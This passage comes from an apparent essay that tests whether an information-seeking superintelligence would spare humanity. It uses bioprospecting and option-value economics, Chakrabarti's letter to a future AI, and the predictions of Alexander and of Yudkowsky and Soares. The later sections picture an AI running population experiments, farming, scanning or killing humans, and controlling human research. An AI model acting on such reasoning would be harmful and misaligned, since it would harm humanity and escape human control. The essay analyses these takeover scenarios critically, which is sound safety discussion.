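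Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that researchers don't search at random. An oil company drills where the geology looks promising, and scientists found one anti-clotting drug candidate after screening the venom of only 70 species of snake. Rausser and Small therefore gave each piece of land its own chance of success and assumed that researchers would test the best ones first. The nth piece is then worth

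aₙ[pₙ(R − Vₙ₊₁) − c],

where aₙ is the chance that the search gets that far, pₙ is the chance of success there, and Vₙ₊₁ is what the rest of the search would have been worth. Promising land earns a premium because it can save many fruitless tests elsewhere. Rausser and Small put the best land at about $9,000 per hectare, more than 400 times the earlier figure.

Costello and Ward reran this model, searching the same land in a different order. Testing at random lowered the value of the best land only from $9,177 to $8,836 per hectare, and starting with the worst land lowered it to $8,455. Knowing where to look therefore explained very little of the difference between $9,177 and $21. Most of it came from other assumptions, above all that only 39,605 species were candidates to provide the drug. Using figures from published research, Costello and Ward calculated an average of $1.23 per hectare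 for the richest land, or $14 if researchers know which species to try first. If all but 62,500 plant species died out, the average would rise to $700.

That last figure suggests that an AI which had already destroyed most species would have a much better reason to spare the rest. Even if tests cost nothing, the $21 for a hectare in Ecuador would rise only to about $62. Rausser and Small prove that when there are plenty of species to test, cheaper tests make the most promising species less valuable, because they save less on testing.

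These prices measure what a drug company would earn, and the company stops searching once it has its drug. An AI that wanted to understand beetles for their own sake would not stop at the first useful one, so each species would keep more of its value. But related species share most of their genes and habits, so the AI would still learn less from the thousandth weevil species than from the first.

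### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's case for delaying irreversible steps, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), helps the defender more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest form of their model, which has two periods. A decision-maker can develop a piece of land in either period but can never undo the development. The benefits in the second period are uncertain until it begins, when the decision-maker learns what they are.

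Suppose an AI could cover a forest with computers and gain 2 units this century and 10 the next. There is a 5% chance that the forest contains something worth 100 units, and if the AI leaves the forest alone, it will find out by the end of this century. Building now yields 12 units. If the AI waits, it gains nothing this century. In the next, it either keeps the forest for 100 units or builds for 10, which gives an average of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5. Waiting is better, even though the forest probably contains nothing that valuable.

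An AI that ignored the chance to learn would get this wrong. It would value the forest at its average of 5 units, plan to build next century for 10, and conclude that waiting is worth less than building now. The difference between 14.5 and 10 is the option value. In general, it is

E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where B₀ is the later benefit of leaving the land alone, B₁ is the later benefit of developing it, and E stands for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This can't be negative, because anyone who learns something before deciding is free to ignore it. Fisher points out that the result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Nor does it always favour waiting. If the computers would yield 5 units this century instead of 2, the AI should build at once.

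The OECD lists three requirements for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Computational irreducibility isn't one of them. If a locked box held the only copy of a starting row for the automaton rule 90, burning it unopened would destroy the row for good. That is a reason to keep the box, even though anyone who opened it could quickly work out any later cell. A computer running rule 30 from one black cell may be going through steps that nobody can skip, but an AI that switches it off loses nothing permanent, because it can start the run again whenever it likes.

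In *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, Chakrabarti (2025) argues that an AI planning to turn planets into computers should wait, because it should expect to know far more later than it does now. If it spares humanity, it keeps the chance to discover reasons for having done so. Chakrabarti adds that the AI might be able to recreate the biosphere, but that this could take more resources than preserving it, and the recreated humans would be less inclined to trust the AI. The letter revises one from 2023 by the economist James Miller and others. Chakrabarti does not rely on irreducibility in this argument and gives no figures for the resources needed to preserve or recreate the biosphere.

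Chakrabarti also asks an AI that is determined to clear the Earth to at least make sure it can restore the planet afterwards. The option-value argument is weak here because it gives the AI a reason to keep what it can't recover, so the better the AI's archive, the less reason it has to keep the original. An AI with frozen seeds and embryos, scans of every brain and the means to revive them would lose fewer options by clearing the Earth than one with no records, though sparing the Earth might still take very little of its resources.

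The waiting also ends. In the forest example, the AI builds after a century in 95 cases out of 100. Chakrabarti accepts a similar limit and asks for a deferral of perhaps hundreds of years rather than a permanent promise.

### Fruit flies and hens

An AI that wanted only data would be satisfied with keeping its subjects alive in a laboratory. Scott Alexander notes in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them. He adds that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats, but once they knew the outcome, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

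An experiment of this kind would need far less than half of humanity. Suppose an AI is testing whether the printing press makes religious upheaval more likely. Since the press spread through the real world only once, the AI could set up 200 isolated societies of 10,000 people and give presses to half of them. If upheaval followed in 70 of the 100 societies with presses and 50 of the 100 without, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one in 250 such experiments. The AI would have used two million people, one four-thousandth of those alive today. Societies that small may not behave like sixteenth-century Europe, but an experiment with larger ones would still need only a minority of humanity.

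Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that had a use for humans to treat them like livestock. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they point out that people have no better source of eggs than hens, but hens still don't live pleasant lives. Factory farms keep them in whatever conditions produce the most eggs for the least money. Farmers have bred some chickens to grow breasts so large that the birds can't walk, and they don't let cattle choose their own mates. Companies are already trying to make beef without cows. Where conditions have improved, they improved because some people care about the animals themselves, which an interest in eggs would never have led to. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI interested only in the truths humans produce would likewise breed more productive humans, store them with as few resources as possible and replace them when it found something better.

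An AI might also dispense with living people. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and use the scans for many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. Later it would lose interest in intelligent life and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. On another page of the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that values its own history. It might preserve human brains "in amber" or keep a file of how people's atoms were arranged, and occasionally run a copy of someone under controlled conditions. They can imagine distant aliens buying the file to run the people in it for their own purposes, but they think it more likely that the AI would just kill everyone.

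These outcomes are only predictions, and Alexander calls his own post overdramatic. But each is consistent with an AI that values information, and none keeps the world running as it is.

### Whether interference spoils the data

A defender can answer that hens are a poor comparison, because caged hens still lay eggs but caged people don't produce the history of a free society. If the AI wants to know what humans do when nobody interferes with them, interfering destroys what it wants to observe. Chakrabarti comes close to this argument in calling humanity an "actual case" of an advanced species produced by evolution.

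Studying animals only in captivity can badly mislead researchers, as it did with wolves. In 1947 Rudolph Schenkel described wolves at Basel Zoo, where unrelated adults shared an enclosure, as fighting for rank under a dominant pair. For decades, many people assumed that wolves generally lived this way. In 1999 David Mech, who had spent many summers watching a wild pack in the Canadian Arctic, reported that a typical pack is a family in which the parents lead their young. A researcher with access only to the zoo's wolves could not have learned this, however much data they gathered.

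The reply works against cages but less well against experiments, because the AI can't learn from undisturbed observation what a different cause would have led to. A careful experimenter would both observe and experiment, leaving some societies alone to compare with the rest. The argument doesn't require leaving everyone alone.

People alive today would also be a doubtful choice for that group. They would know, or soon find out, that a superintelligence exists, and this would change their politics, work and religion more than most experiments could. To study humans free of its influence, the AI might have to raise new ones who had never heard of it, in something like the *Truman Show* worlds that one of Dekan's commenters imagined, and this could give it a reason to replace us.

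If the AI chose to leave today's humanity alone, it could not cure diseases, prevent famines or stop wars, because any of these would change the course of events. Unlike the animals a zoologist studies, people left to themselves might also build a superintelligence that competed with their observer. To prevent this, the AI would have to control what people researched and which machines they built, and so would interfere with human history in the area where it was moving fastest.

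Scientists persuaded the Soviet government to set land aside so that they could study nature undisturbed. Biologists defended these strict reserves, called zapovedniki, as a baseline for measuring the effects of farming and forestry elsewhere. By 1951 there were 128, covering about 0.5 per cent of the country. That year the government closed 88 and cut the total area by almost nine-tenths, partly to open the land to economic use.
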